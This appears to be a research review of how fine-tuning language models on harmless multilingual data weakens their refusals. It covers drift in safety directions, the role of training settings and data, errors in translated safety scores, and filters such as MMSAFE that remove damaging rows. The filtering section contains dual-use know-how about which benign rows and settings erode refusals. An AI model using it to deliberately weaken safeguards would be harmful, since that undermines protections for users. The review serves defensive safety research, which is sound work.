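However, compliance can also fall without damage to the model. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics, the share of harmful answers fell from 27.0% to 8.5% while accuracy rose from 57.7% to 72.8%. The larger Qwen models in the Hawkins experiment also became less compliant. Some of the drop in Qwen3-0.6B may therefore reflect a tendency of the Qwen family, which starts out unusually compliant, and not only the weakness of its smallest model.

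### Languages with more and less data

Developers do not publish how much of each language their pretraining data contained, so Hawkins and colleagues used the 0-to-5 scale of online data instead. They calculated Spearman's rank correlation between a language's level on that scale and the ratio by which compliance changed. This statistic measures how closely the two sets of values agree in rank, from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least as strong as the one observed if the two were unrelated.

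| Model | Local evaluation | English evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.70 (p = 0.035) | 0.57 (p = 0.106) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.84 (p = 0.005) | 0.16 (p = 0.689) |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.45 (p = 0.224) | 0.40 (p = 0.288) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.23 (p = 0.560) | −0.11 (p = 0.772) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.62 (p = 0.078) | 0.24 (p = 0.533) |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.31 (p = 0.426) | 0.56 (p = 0.114) |

Compliance increased most in languages with plenty of data, although earlier tests had found models less safe in low-resource languages. These findings are compatible because the earlier tests measured how safe models were before tuning, while the results here show how much tuning changed them. A model may need to know a language fairly well before tuning on 1,000 rows can make it more compliant in that language.

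The evidence is thin, though. If the twelve correlation tests were independent, about half of such tables would contain a p-value below 0.05 by chance. A standard correction (dividing 0.05 by 12) lowers the threshold to 0.004, which even the Llama-3.2-1B result narrowly misses. Each correlation also uses only nine languages. Irish has both the least online data and by far the worst translations, so it could produce part of the pattern for reasons unrelated to pretraining. Hawkins and colleagues add that the correlation weakens as models get larger. It did in all three families in local evaluation, but in English it strengthened in both Llama and Qwen.

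### How far the safety direction moves

Hawkins and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers converts the text into lists of numbers called hidden states. Let h_ℓ(x) be the hidden state at layer ℓ for the last token of prompt x. The team took 44 harmful prompts, one from each SORRY-Bench topic, and 44 harmless ones, and subtracted one average from the other:

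v_ℓ = mean of h_ℓ(x) over harmful prompts − mean of h_ℓ(x) over harmless prompts.

The vector v_ℓ is the safety direction. Oppong and colleagues computed their English refusal signal in the same way. The drift of the safety direction is the change that fine-tuning causes:

Δv_ℓ = v_ℓ(tuned) − v_ℓ(original).

They measured the drift four fifths of the way through each model's layers, where tuned and original models had generally moved furthest apart. They then used principal component analysis, a method for summarising many numbers with a few, to reduce each drift vector to two coordinates, z₁ and z₂. These two kept 65% to 78% of the variation. The displacement of a tuned model is

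d = √(z₁² + z₂²).

In four models, refusals changed more in copies whose safety direction had moved slightly than in copies where it had moved further. In both Llama models, the copies with the smallest displacement had the largest increases in English compliance, and copies with larger displacements were closer to their original behaviour. In Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B, copies with small displacements refused more, and compliance returned towards its original level as the displacement grew. Gemma-3-1B and Qwen3-0.6B showed no consistent relation between displacement and compliance, although their behaviour had changed drastically.

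Hawkins and colleagues interpret this as a difference in how the architectures resolve uncertainty after a small disturbance, with Llama defaulting to compliance and the two 4-billion-parameter models to refusal. This is a hypothesis, because they did not measure uncertainty. The correlations themselves may depend heavily on English, since a single extreme point among nine can create a trend. In five of the six models, the English-tuned copy had moved furthest, and its compliance rate often stayed close to the original.

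The displacement d measures only distance, so a shift that separates harmful from harmless prompts more clearly can have the same value as one that blurs them. The analysis also relates d only to compliance in English, so it cannot explain the local increases, such as the fourfold one in Portuguese.

Nikkumbh and colleagues give another reason to doubt that the distance prompts move along the refusal direction explains the loss of safety. Korean and English prompts moved equally far in their model, yet only the Korean answers became noticeably less safe, as measured by their guard. When they added the direction back into the tuned model, the share of Korean answers to a set of harmful prompts that the guard flagged fell from 21.2% to 1.2%, but the model also refused a quarter of harmless requests.

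Experiments that change a model's internal state and observe the effect are stronger evidence than correlations. *RefusalGuard* (2026) presents a training method that preserves the internal structure associated with refusals while a model learns school mathematics. Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B stayed much safer with this method than with ordinary LoRA training. Damage to that structure is therefore a plausible cause of lost refusals in English, even though the simple displacement measure does not predict them well.

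### Are the training settings to blame?

The main objection to results like these is that careless training causes the damage. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue this in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*. They trained all the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, and with standard settings the model answered 16.0% of a set of harmful prompts. When they adjusted the learning rate, the batch size and the number of batches combined before each update, the model answered 4.6% of the prompts, and its score for following ordinary instructions rose from 4.5 to 4.9 out of 10.

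Their explanation is that a model remains useful over a wide range of weights but refuses harmful requests only within a narrower one. Large or noisy updates can move the weights out of the narrower range without visible loss of usefulness. To test this, they added random noise to the weights, and refusals disappeared well before usefulness did.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues reach a related conclusion by choosing settings as a developer would, for the best accuracy on the task. After training on school mathematics, the most accurate versions of three of their four models gave only slightly more harmful answers than the originals, with increases of 0.2 to 1.8 points.

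Set against these numbers, the 35-point rise in Gemma-3-1B looks like a product of the strong setting, α/r = 8. But the ratio alone does not determine how strongly LoRA changes a model. The change in the weights is (α/r)BA, and B starts at zero. AdamW, the training algorithm that Hawkins and colleagues used, moves each entry of B by roughly the learning rate η at each step, almost regardless of the size of the gradient. After t steps in a consistent direction, the entries of B are about ηt in size, and the weights have changed by about

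(α/r) × η × t × (the size of A's contribution).

Early in training, the strength of the update depends on the product of α/r and the learning rate, so a high α/r with a low learning rate can produce an update of ordinary strength.

For comparison, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a general handbook, gives typical values for LoRA. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a low ratio and a high learning rate by default. In *Accidental Vulnerability* (2025), Pandey, Simko and colleagues studied how different datasets affect the safeguards of Llama-3.1-8B.

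| Source | α/r | Learning rate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawkins and colleagues, main runs | 8 | 0.00005 | 0.0004 |
| Hawkins and colleagues, cautious runs | 2 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 |
| Nikkumbh and colleagues | 2 | 0.0002 | 0.0004 |
| Pandey and colleagues | 2 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 |
| *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* | 1 to 2 | 0.0001 to 0.0003 | 0.0001 to 0.0006 |
| *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |

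By this measure, the main runs were well within normal practice, and the cautious runs were at its lower end. The product leaves out the batch size and the number of steps, which also matter. Typical settings may still be careless, as Kim and colleagues would argue, but many developers use them.

The cautious runs show how much the setting matters. Hawkins and colleagues repeated the training at α/r = 2 for the smallest model in each family, in three languages and with three seeds. Gemma-3-1B's compliance in English rose from 30.2% to 44.1% after English tuning, 36.8% after Portuguese and 44.8% after Hindi. The table gives the change from the original model in percentage points.

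| Model and training language | English prompts, α/r = 2 | English prompts, α/r = 8 | Local prompts, α/r = 2 | Local prompts, α/r = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B, English | +13.9 | +35.3 | – | – |
| Gemma-3-1B, Portuguese | +6.6 | +41.8 | +24.8 | +42.6 |
| Gemma-3-1B, Hindi | +14.6 | +46.6 | +26.7 | +25.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, English | +0.5 | +3.9 | – | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Portuguese | +7.6 | +15.0 | +12.7 | +12.6 |
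| Llama-3.2-1B, Hindi | +8.5 | +16.0 | +2.3 | −9.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, English | −16.4 | −13.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3-0.6B, Portuguese | −14.6 | −10.7 | −17.8 | −22.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, Hindi | −37.2 | −46.7 | −29.7 | −37.5 |

The objection is partly right, since the gentler setting removed between 61% and 84% of the rise in Gemma-3-1B's English compliance. Hawkins and colleagues say that every model still drifted significantly, but the English-tuned Llama-3.2-1B moved by only half a percentage point, or about two prompts out of 440. The ranking of languages also depends on the setting. Tuning on Portuguese weakened Gemma-3-1B's English refusals more than tuning on English did at the strong setting, but less at the gentler one.

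The cautious setting reduced the rise in compliance much less in local languages than in English. The increases in Hindi for Gemma-3-1B and in Portuguese for Llama-3.2-1B were about as large as at the strong setting. Portuguese tuning raised Gemma-3-1B's compliance almost equally in English and Portuguese at the strong setting, but by 6.6 points in English and 24.8 in Portuguese at the cautious setting. More cautious training therefore made the problem smaller overall but harder to detect with English tests.

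In Nikkumbh and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning raised the share of Korean answers that their guard flagged by 14 percentage points. The rise was 13 or 17 points when they halved or doubled the learning rate, and 21 when they halved the number of epochs. They tried each variation with one seed, and the guard overstates such rises. Random updates of the same size as the learned one hardly changed the share of flagged Korean answers. This qualifies Kim and colleagues' explanation. Enough random noise can destroy refusals, but the damage from an ordinary fine-tuning update depends on what the model learned, not merely on the update's size.

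Kim and colleagues also found that careful settings did not solve the problem completely. On a collection of harder prompts designed to get around refusals, their best settings for Llama-2 reduced harmful answers only from 57.5% to 48.9%. On the simpler prompts, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model still answered 13.3% and Microsoft's Phi-3 answered 18.3%. Training with LoRA was much less damaging than training all the weights, so the multilingual experiment's use of LoRA was already fairly safe.

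All their training and testing were in English. Nobody has yet searched for the settings that make a model most useful in Portuguese, for example, and then measured its refusals in Portuguese, so it is unclear how much of the local drift a careful developer could avoid.

### What the training data contribute

Different harmless datasets have very different effects under similar training, so settings cannot be the whole explanation. Kim and colleagues found that Llama-2 answered 16.0% of harmful prompts after training on Dolly and 18.5% after Alpaca. It answered none after training on 15,000 rows of ORCA, another instruction dataset, and 0.2% after 50,000 rows.

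To separate the effect of the answers' content from that of the training process, Fraser and colleagues kept the questions from Dolly and Alpaca but fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on its own answers. Compliance stayed far lower than after training on the original answers, and with Dolly's questions it fell slightly after one epoch. Fine-tuning therefore does little harm when the answers are already typical of the model. In Multilingual-Benign-Tune, Gemini wrote every answer, so the answers were atypical of all six models to some degree. They may have been even less typical in languages that a model rarely writes. Fine-tuning each model on its own answers to the Portuguese questions would test this.

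It is less clear which properties of a dataset matter. Pandey and colleagues compared six datasets and found that attacks on the tuned model succeeded more often when the training answers were longer, more toxic or less varied in vocabulary. But the two datasets of harmful material had by far the largest effects, so these correlations are weak evidence about harmless data. Training on Alpaca raised the average success rate of the attacks only from 18.8% to 20.4%, and two datasets on law and cybersecurity raised it to 21.7%. If answer length does matter, unequal token counts would complicate comparisons between languages.

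Findings conflict on how the similarity between safety examples and new training data affects refusals. In experiments with Gemma-2, *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that refusals last longer when the new data are less similar to the original safety training examples. Kim and colleagues found that, of the datasets they compared, the harmless ORCA data were the most similar to a set of safety examples. But they used a public safety dataset rather than the model's own safety training data, and all the similarities were close to zero. They doubt that similarity alone can explain the result.

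The damage may also come from a small part of a dataset. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) cites earlier work that found it concentrated in an identifiable subset of harmless examples, which makes it possible to filter them out. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) describes training as moving a model out of the safe range of weights when the best weights for the new task lie outside that range. This would combine the explanations based on data with those based on settings, because the data would determine the direction in which the weights move and the settings would determine how far.

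The experiment compares nine languages but tests only one kind of harmless data, so its results may not apply to other kinds. All nine versions derive from rows that Gemini modelled on Dolly, one of the two datasets best known for weakening refusals. A parallel translation of ORCA might produce much less drift, or it might show that data that are safe to train on in English are not safe in Hindi.

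## How far automatic safety scores can be trusted in each language

Each non-English compliance rate in the multilingual experiment depends on three models: the one being tested, a translator and a judge. If the translator or the judge makes an error, the measured rate changes even though the tested model's behavior has not.

### One Portuguese answer, from prompt to verdict

Hawkins and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the Portuguese rows and print part of its answer to a Portuguese prompt about a neo-Nazi organisation. NLLB-200 translated the Portuguese answer into English, and SORRY-Bench's judge, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, labelled the translation as compliance. The answer praised membership for the mentoring and teaching it offers, so a much rougher translation would have received the same label.

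Hawkins and colleagues expect this to hold generally, because a judge can usually tell compliance from refusal without a precise translation. That is reasonable for clear cases, but less convincing when an answer opens with a warning and then helps anyway, or when the translation drops a "not" and turns advice against something into advice for it.

Reviewers checked 100 back-translations per language and counted one as accurate if the English kept the meaning of the original answer. Accuracy was 99% for Hindi, 95% for Danish, 94% for Portuguese, 92% for Spanish and Greek, 91% for Chinese, and 74% for Irish and Tagalog. The gap between 74% and 91% is too wide to be chance, since their exact 95% intervals are 64% to 82% and 84% to 96%.

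This check covers only the translations. Hawkins and colleagues do not report how often a native speaker reading the original answer would agree with the judge's verdict. They also give only one accuracy figure per language, so readers cannot tell whether accuracy differs between the original and the tuned models.

### How scoring errors hide or inflate drift

Let c be the true share of answers that comply. Let s be the share of complying answers that the pipeline counts as compliance, and f the share of all other answers that it wrongly counts as compliance. The measured rate is then

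m = s·c + f·(1 − c).

If s and f are the same before and after fine-tuning, the measured drift is

Δm = (s − f)·Δc.

Constant errors therefore make the drift look smaller than it is. With s = 0.9 and f = 0.05, a true rise of 20 points appears as 17 points. Ratios, which Hawkins and colleagues use to compare languages, can shrink much more. With the same errors, a fourfold rise from 5% to 20% appears as a 2.4-fold rise.

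If fine-tuning changes the pipeline's error rates, measured compliance can drift even when true compliance does not. Suppose true compliance stays at 20% and s at 0.9, while f rises from 0.02 to 0.10. Measured compliance then rises from 19.6% to 26.0%. Fine-tuning could easily change the error rates, because it can alter the length, style and even the language of a model's answers, and translators and judges handle some kinds of text better than others.

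Irish and Tagalog are among the four languages in the experiment with the least online data. If back-translation hides more drift in these two, that would partly explain the finding that compliance rose most in languages with plenty of data. It may be relevant that, for five of the six models, this correlation was stronger in local evaluation than in English, where there is no translation step.

Nikkumbh and colleagues, the Purdue University team that studied Tiny Aya Global, showed how much back-translation can change safety scores. When their guard was run on the model's original Swahili answers to harmful prompts, it flagged 6.2% before fine-tuning and an average of 6.6% afterwards. They then used NLLB-200 to translate the unflagged answers into English and ran the guard on the translations. This raised the totals to 17.9% and 26.6%, so the measured increase after fine-tuning went from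 less than half a percentage point to almost nine. The procedure could only add flags, and nobody checked the translations, so the extra flags may reflect harm that the guard missed in Swahili or errors introduced by translation.

### A guard that needs no translation

The main part of the Purdue study *Lost in Refusal* (November 2026) tests how much of a rise in answers flagged by a guard model is real. The team trained Tiny Aya Global on 1,800 harmless Bactrian-X rows, the same 600 instructions in English, Korean and Chinese, and repeated the training with three seeds. Each tuned copy answered 291 MultiJail prompts in those three languages and in Swahili, which was not in the training data. The guard, Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B, labelled each answer safe, controversial or unsafe, and the flagged rate counts both controversial and unsafe answers.

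To check the guard, the authors labelled 120 answers, 30 per language, without seeing its verdicts, and required it to agree with at least 80% of their labels. It met this standard in English and Chinese, met it exactly in Korean (24 of 30) and failed in Swahili. Three other judges agreed with 18, 20 and 22 of the Korean labels. With only 30 Korean answers, the 95% interval for the guard's agreement is 61% to 92%, so the test cannot show that it is better in Korean than the judge that agreed with 22.

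The team preregistered the study, writing down its predictions and tests before running the tests, but it already knew the results for the first seed from an earlier stage. Only three predictions, tested on the other two seeds, are therefore confirmatory. One concerned a repair method, and the other two are in the table. Everything else is exploratory. The team chose those analyses after seeing related results and did not correct for the large number of checks. The figures are averages over all three seeds, in percentage points.

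| Change after fine-tuning, by the guard's labels | Size | 95% interval | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean flagged rate, minus the English change | +11.8 | 6.8 to 16.7 | Confirmatory on two seeds |
| Swahili refusals | −9.3 | −13.7 to −5.2 | Confirmatory on two seeds |
| Korean flagged rate, no Korean training rows | +13.2 | 9.4 to 17.2 | Exploratory |
| Korean flagged rate on harmless prompts | +5.5 | 2.1 to 9.1 | Exploratory |

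The Korean flagged rate rose from 5.2% to 17.9%. The team detected no change in the English rate (estimate +0.9 points, interval −1.8 to +3.8), but refusals of harmful English prompts fell by 5.3 points.

The Korean flagged rate rose about as much in the copies trained without any Korean rows, where it was between 18.2% and 18.6%, so bad Korean training data is not needed to produce the rise. Training on English rows alone raised the rate by 8.0 points, and training on Chinese rows alone raised it by 11.6. Bad Korean rows may still have added to the effect, since 7 of 30 failed a spot check in which the team had allowed for 3 failures.

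Another possible cause was the limit of 256 tokens per answer, which cut off 34% of the original model's Korean answers but only 8% of those from the copy trained with the first seed. When the team generated the cut-off answers again with a higher limit, the average rise was 13.2 points, almost the same as before. But the same guard scored the new answers, so the rerun doesn't test whether the guard's verdicts are right.

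### What Korean readers found

The team then asked four people to read Korean answers from before and after fine-tuning, without telling them which were which. All the readings used the first seed, where the guard had measured a rise of 14.1 points. One reader was an author, and the other three (A, B and C) were native Korean speakers from outside the team.

| Reader | Prompts | Marked unsafe, before → after | Flagged by the guard, same prompts | Reader's estimate of the rise |
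|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author, first reading | 94 | 1 → 5 | 2 → 11 | None detected (p = 0.22) |
| Author, second reading | 145 | 5 → 11 | 6 → 18 | None detected (p = 0.07) |
| A | 225 | 11 → 28 | 13 → 54 | +6.0 points |
| B | 150 | 26 → 52 | 12 → 53 | +10.4 points |
| C | 150 | 12 → 39 | 12 → 53 | +9.6 points |

The estimates for A, B and C correct for the choice of prompts. Each of these readers received all 53 prompts on which the guard's verdict had changed, but only some of the other 238. For reader A, the number of unsafe answers rose by 16 on the 53 prompts and by 1 on a sample of 172 others. Scaling the sample up to all 238 gives

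(16 + 238 × 1/172) / 291 = 6.0%.

The guard's own count rose by 41, which is 14.1% of 291. The outside readers therefore confirmed between about 40% and 75% of that rise.

Reader B was stricter than reader C, marking 26 of the same 150 original answers as unsafe, while C marked 12. After fine-tuning, their counts rose by almost the same number, 26 for B and 27 for C. They were evidently not just suspicious of tuned answers, because on 40 English prompts both marked slightly fewer answers unsafe after fine-tuning than before. That English sample is too small to rule out a modest change in either direction.

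The author's readings look like a contradiction, but they were too small to settle the matter. The team used the exact McNemar test, which considers only the prompts whose mark changed. If fine-tuning had no effect, a change in either direction would be equally likely. In the first reading, five answers changed to unsafe and one changed to safe, which gives

p = 2 × (1 + 6) / 2⁶ = 0.22.

In the second reading, seven changes went in one direction and one in the other. Combining both readings gives twelve against two, for which the same formula gives p = 0.013. The combined figure is not a proper test, since the team added the second reading only because the first had failed. Still, the author's marks point in the same direction as everyone else's, though the author knew what result to expect and could often guess from an answer's length whether it came from the tuned model.

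The author's first reading, of answers to randomly chosen prompts, also suggests why the guard overstates the rise. Before fine-tuning, the guard flagged 1 of the 97 answers that the author marked safe; afterwards, it flagged 6 of 89. This means f in the formula above rose from about 1% to 7%, which on its own would add roughly five points to the measured drift. These counts are small, but the same shift appears in the author's second reading.

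The human evidence is weaker than the guard's in one respect. The author registered both readings in advance and detected no rise. Reader A's reading was also registered, but the marks came back in a form the plan had ruled out, so the team treat the result as exploratory. They drew the sheet for readers B and C without registering it. Nobody has read answers from the two seeds behind the confirmatory results.

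### A check with harmless prompts

Readers are expensive, so the team also tried a cheaper check. A guard that reacts only to harm should flag few answers to harmless prompts, and fine-tuning on harmless data should not change the number much. The team used 250 XSTest prompts that sound dangerous but are not, such as how to kill a computer process. In Korean, the share of flagged answers rose from 5.6% to 11.1% after fine-tuning.

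If this 5.5-point rise on harmless prompts is entirely the guard's reaction to the style of tuned answers, subtracting it reduces the rise on harmful prompts from 12.7 to 7.2 points (interval 2.0 to 12.4), which is close to what the readers found. The same subtraction would remove the Chinese rise, since flags in Chinese rose by 4.4 points on harmful prompts and 7.5 on harmless ones. The guard's reaction to style does not explain why Korean drifted more than English, because the team detected no difference between the two languages on harmless prompts.

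The subtraction may remove too much, because a model that has become less cautious answers more of these questions, and some of its answers may deserve to be flagged. Nobody has read these answers or checked the Korean and Chinese versions of the XSTest prompts, which language models produced.

The results were less clear for a second model, IBM's Granite 4.1 with 3 billion parameters. The guard's flagged rate for the model in Korean rose from 19.2% to 40.3%, while flags on harmless Korean prompts rose by 13.1 points. The author marked 83 of 150 answers unsafe before fine-tuning and 84 after. Reader A's count rose from 9 to 14 on 75 of those prompts, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.23). The rises for reader B, from 9 to 20 on 50 prompts, and reader C, from 7 to 15 on 49, are statistically significant.

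The author seems to have applied a different standard from the three outside readers. Of the 100 Granite answers that all four people read, the author marked 57 unsafe and the others marked between 20 and 29. The team calls the rise in unsafe Granite answers likely but not established. That seems fair, because two of the three outside readers detected the rise and the third's count also went up.

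### Answers that neither refuse nor comply

A score with only two outcomes can conceal differences between answers. *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break*, a Cohere Labs report by a volunteer team in the company's research community, describes this problem. The team wrote harmful prompts that switch between English and Hindi or English and Romanian within a sentence, as many bilingual people do, and tested them on Tiny Aya Global, the model also used in the Purdue study.

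Before any fine-tuning, a score with only two labels, safe and unsafe, would have rated 96% of the answers safe, but the model had refused only 66% of the prompts. Most of the other 30% rated safe were replies in the wrong language, translations of the prompt, or incoherent text, which the team call confused answers. After the team fine-tuned the model on harmful English data, 44% to 45% of its answers were confused.

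Confused answers are harmless in themselves, but they make the model look safer than it may turn out to be. As models improve, they will understand more of the prompts that now confuse them. If this model came to understand all of them, its rate of harmful answers could stay at 4% or rise to about 34%, and Cohere Labs cannot predict which. Some of the local drift in the Hawkins experiment may have arisen this way, if fine-tuning helped the models understand requests that had confused them.

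In the Purdue figures, the guard labelled 59.8% of the Korean answers to harmful prompts as refusals before fine-tuning and flagged 5.2%, so at least 35% were neither. Some of these will have been sensible, harmless replies. In Swahili, refusals fell by 9.3 points after fine-tuning, but the flagged rate hardly changed. The answers that replaced refusals could be safe, confused, or harmful in a way that the guard misses in Swahili, and we can't tell which from its labels.

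More labels help only if judges can apply them. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test for South Asian languages, uses four: safe, unsafe, refusal and ambiguous. Eighteen bilingual annotators checked 3,000 answers that GPT-4o had labelled, and agreement was moderately good (kappa 0.64). Giving partial credit for near misses, such as ambiguous instead of unsafe, raised kappa to 0.67. *IndicSafe* takes this as a sign that many disagreements are borderline cases, but such a small increase suggests that a good number are not.

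### Judges and people in ten languages

A group of government institutes led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the widest comparison between automatic judges and people. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes announced the exercise in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* in February 2025, so the models are now old. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report the full results in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. They gave two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaking (attempts to get around a model's safeguards). A third model judged the answers, and people then reviewed them.

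The judge and the reviewers disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In the other four languages, including English, it was 5% or less. Disagreement was higher in Japanese than in Telugu, which has far less data available, and was low in Malay and Kiswahili, so reliability does not simply follow the amount of data. The most common cause of disagreement was that the judge often accepted answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful content.

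The Japanese team also published the direction of the errors for one set of 400 prompts.

| Japanese answers, 400 per model | Unacceptable, by human review | Unacceptable, by the judge | Missed by the judge | Wrongly rejected by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 81 | 41 | 40 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 30 | 11 | 19 | 0 |

This judge flagged only 51% of the unacceptable answers from one model and 37% from the other. The two models' rates of unacceptable answers differed by 12.8 points in the reviewers' ratings but by only 7.5 points in the judge's. A judge like this one would understate safety drift, whereas the Purdue guard overstated it. The reviewers could see the judge's verdicts as they worked, which may have biased their ratings towards those verdicts, so the true disagreement could be larger.

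Models do not always answer in the language of the prompt. In that Japanese test, 62% of the answers were in English, and one of the models answered more than three quarters of Telugu prompts in English. A score for Japanese may therefore largely reflect how the model behaves when it replies in English.

Human judgments are not a fixed standard either. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed, and some changed their minds after rereading an answer. For one prompt about disabling copyright protection, the models' French and English answers were similar, but the French reviewer considered the detail usable and the English reviewer did not. Vij and colleagues estimate that more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages came from real differences in the answers, so inconsistent reviewing is a smaller problem than this example might suggest.

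No single correction would work for every language, because automatic judges are too lenient in some and too strict in others. In Kiswahili, the judge sometimes rejected answers that reviewers considered safe. A follow-up exercise, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), tested models that carry out tasks with software tools. The reviewers' main sheet did not show the judges' verdicts. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with the reviewers 15% to 36% of the time, and the other 23% to 41%. Both judges were usually more lenient than the reviewers, but in Mandarin both were stricter.

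Guidance for developers and researchers has since addressed the problem. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, cites the Japanese and Telugu gaps. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) includes a checklist item for researchers on whether people evaluated at least a subset of the data in each language. Nikkumbh and colleagues have verdicts from outside readers for Korean and for 40 English prompts, but not for the six other languages in which they measured drift, including Thai and Vietnamese.

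## Using open data to filter training sets and restore refusals

If a model refuses fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless data, its developers can remove the training examples that weaken refusals most, or add examples of refusals. Both methods need safe and unsafe answers for comparison, and open multilingual datasets supply these in languages other than English.

### Why some harmless rows do more damage

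He, Xia and Henderson (2024) showed in *What is in Your Safe Data?* that some harmless rows weaken refusals more than others, a difference that filtering depends on. They ranked the rows of Alpaca by comparing the weight change each would cause in Llama-2-7B-Chat with the changes caused by ten harmful answers and by safe answers to the same requests. After training on the 100 rows ranked riskiest, the model gave fully harmful answers to 66.5% of test requests, compared with 13.0% after training on 100 random rows and 3.8% after training on the 100 ranked safest. Without the safe answers in the comparison, the lowest-ranked rows did about as much damage as the highest-ranked ones.

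Many of the risky rows were lists or maths problems, which no reviewer would think to remove, and ordinary content filters don't find them either. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on the 1,000 Dolly rows that a guard model rated safest. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 66.75% of the requests in one test, compared with 37.00% after training on random rows. Selecting rows with DataShield's own ranking reduced the figure to 2.00%. This ranking estimates how much further towards compliance each training answer lies than the model's own answer would.

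Computing a weight change for every row is slow, so Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, used the model's hidden states instead. Their method, LARF, finds the one layer that most affects refusals and compares each row with safe and unsafe examples there. It ranked Alpaca in half an hour on one processor. (A ranking that identifies damaging rows could also be misused.)

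### How MMSAFE scores a row

*Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that the most sensitive layers differ between languages. It introduced a filter called MMSAFE that uses several layers, whereas LARF relies on one.

To find the layers, they took one layer at a time, multiplied both of its main components (attention and feed-forward) by 1.2, and left the rest of the model alone. They counted the model's safe responses to 2,000 harmful requests in each of 18 languages, then repeated the count with a factor of 0.8. The sensitivity of layer l in language m is

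S = |C(1.2) − C(0.8)|,

where C is the number of safe responses. The layer with the highest total over all the languages becomes the shared layer. Each language also gets its own two most sensitive layers from those that remain. In Llama-3.1-8B, layer 8 is shared, Korean adds layers 12 and 14, and Dutch adds 18 and 19. The count relies on refusal phrases such as "I cannot" in the first 32 tokens, so an incomplete phrase list in one language could lead to the wrong layers.

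Li, Song and colleagues next computed average representations of safe and unsafe answers. For each of the 18 languages, they took 800 safe and 800 unsafe question-answer pairs from two open datasets made for training guards. At each chosen layer, they averaged the hidden states over the tokens of each answer, then over all the safe pairs to get a vector c_safe and over all the unsafe pairs to get c_unsafe.

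A candidate training row x has its own average hidden state r(x) at each layer. The filter compares it with the two reference vectors using cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The row's score at layer l is

s_l(x) = cos(r(x), c_unsafe) − cos(r(x), c_safe),

so a positive score means that the row resembles the unsafe answers more than the safe ones. The final score combines the layers:

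s(x) = s_shared(x) + λ × (mean score over the language's own layers).

The weight λ was 1 in the main experiments.

Suppose a team uses Llama-3.1-8B to score a Korean row containing a request for a short story about a flood. The similarities in this table are invented.

| Layer | Similarity to unsafe average | Similarity to safe average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (shared) | 0.41 | 0.44 | −0.03 |
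| 12 (Korean) | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| 14 (Korean) | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.11 |

The final score is −0.03 + (0.09 + 0.11)/2 = 0.07. Layer 8 alone would place the row slightly closer to the safe answers, but the two Korean layers outweigh it. If the team kept only rows scoring below −0.02, it would drop this one. The disaster story is realistic, since the real high-scoring rows often contained fictional disasters, crime or violence.

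MMSAFE uses only the shared layer for languages outside the 18. These include four of the nine languages in Multilingual-Benign-Tune (Danish, Greek, Irish and Tagalog), so MMSAFE would treat them much as a single-layer method does. Scores from one layer may also have a different range from scores from three, so filtering a pool that mixes both kinds of language could change each language's share of the training data.

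### What MMSAFE achieved

Li, Song and colleagues tested the filter on two 8-billion-parameter Llama models and on Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. They drew training rows from two pools, the Aya Dataset and the rows labelled safe in NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-Guard-v3, which together hold over 400,000 rows. Each filtering method selected the 20% of a pool it ranked safest. After fine-tuning on those rows with LoRA, each model answered the prompts in LinguaSafe, XSafety and MultiJail, and a guard model counted the harmful answers.

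The table shows harmful answers as a percentage of the number after random selection, averaged over the two pools and three tests. Bi-Anchoring is He and colleagues' method, and SEAL trains a separate model to rank the rows.

| Model | SEAL | Bi-Anchoring | LARF | MMSAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 106.4% | 81.4% | 41.5% | 37.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 102.3% | 44.9% | 31.5% | 31.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.7% | 65.9% | 56.4% | 46.5% |
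| Qwen3-32B | 77.3% | 74.9% | 51.9% | 41.1% |

On average, MMSAFE led to 60.7% fewer harmful answers than random selection. It beat LARF, the best single-layer method, by 6.0 percentage points. Most of that gain came from the Qwen models, whose sensitive layers vary more between languages, which is consistent with the explanation given for why the extra layers help. On Llama-3.1-8B, LARF was slightly better.

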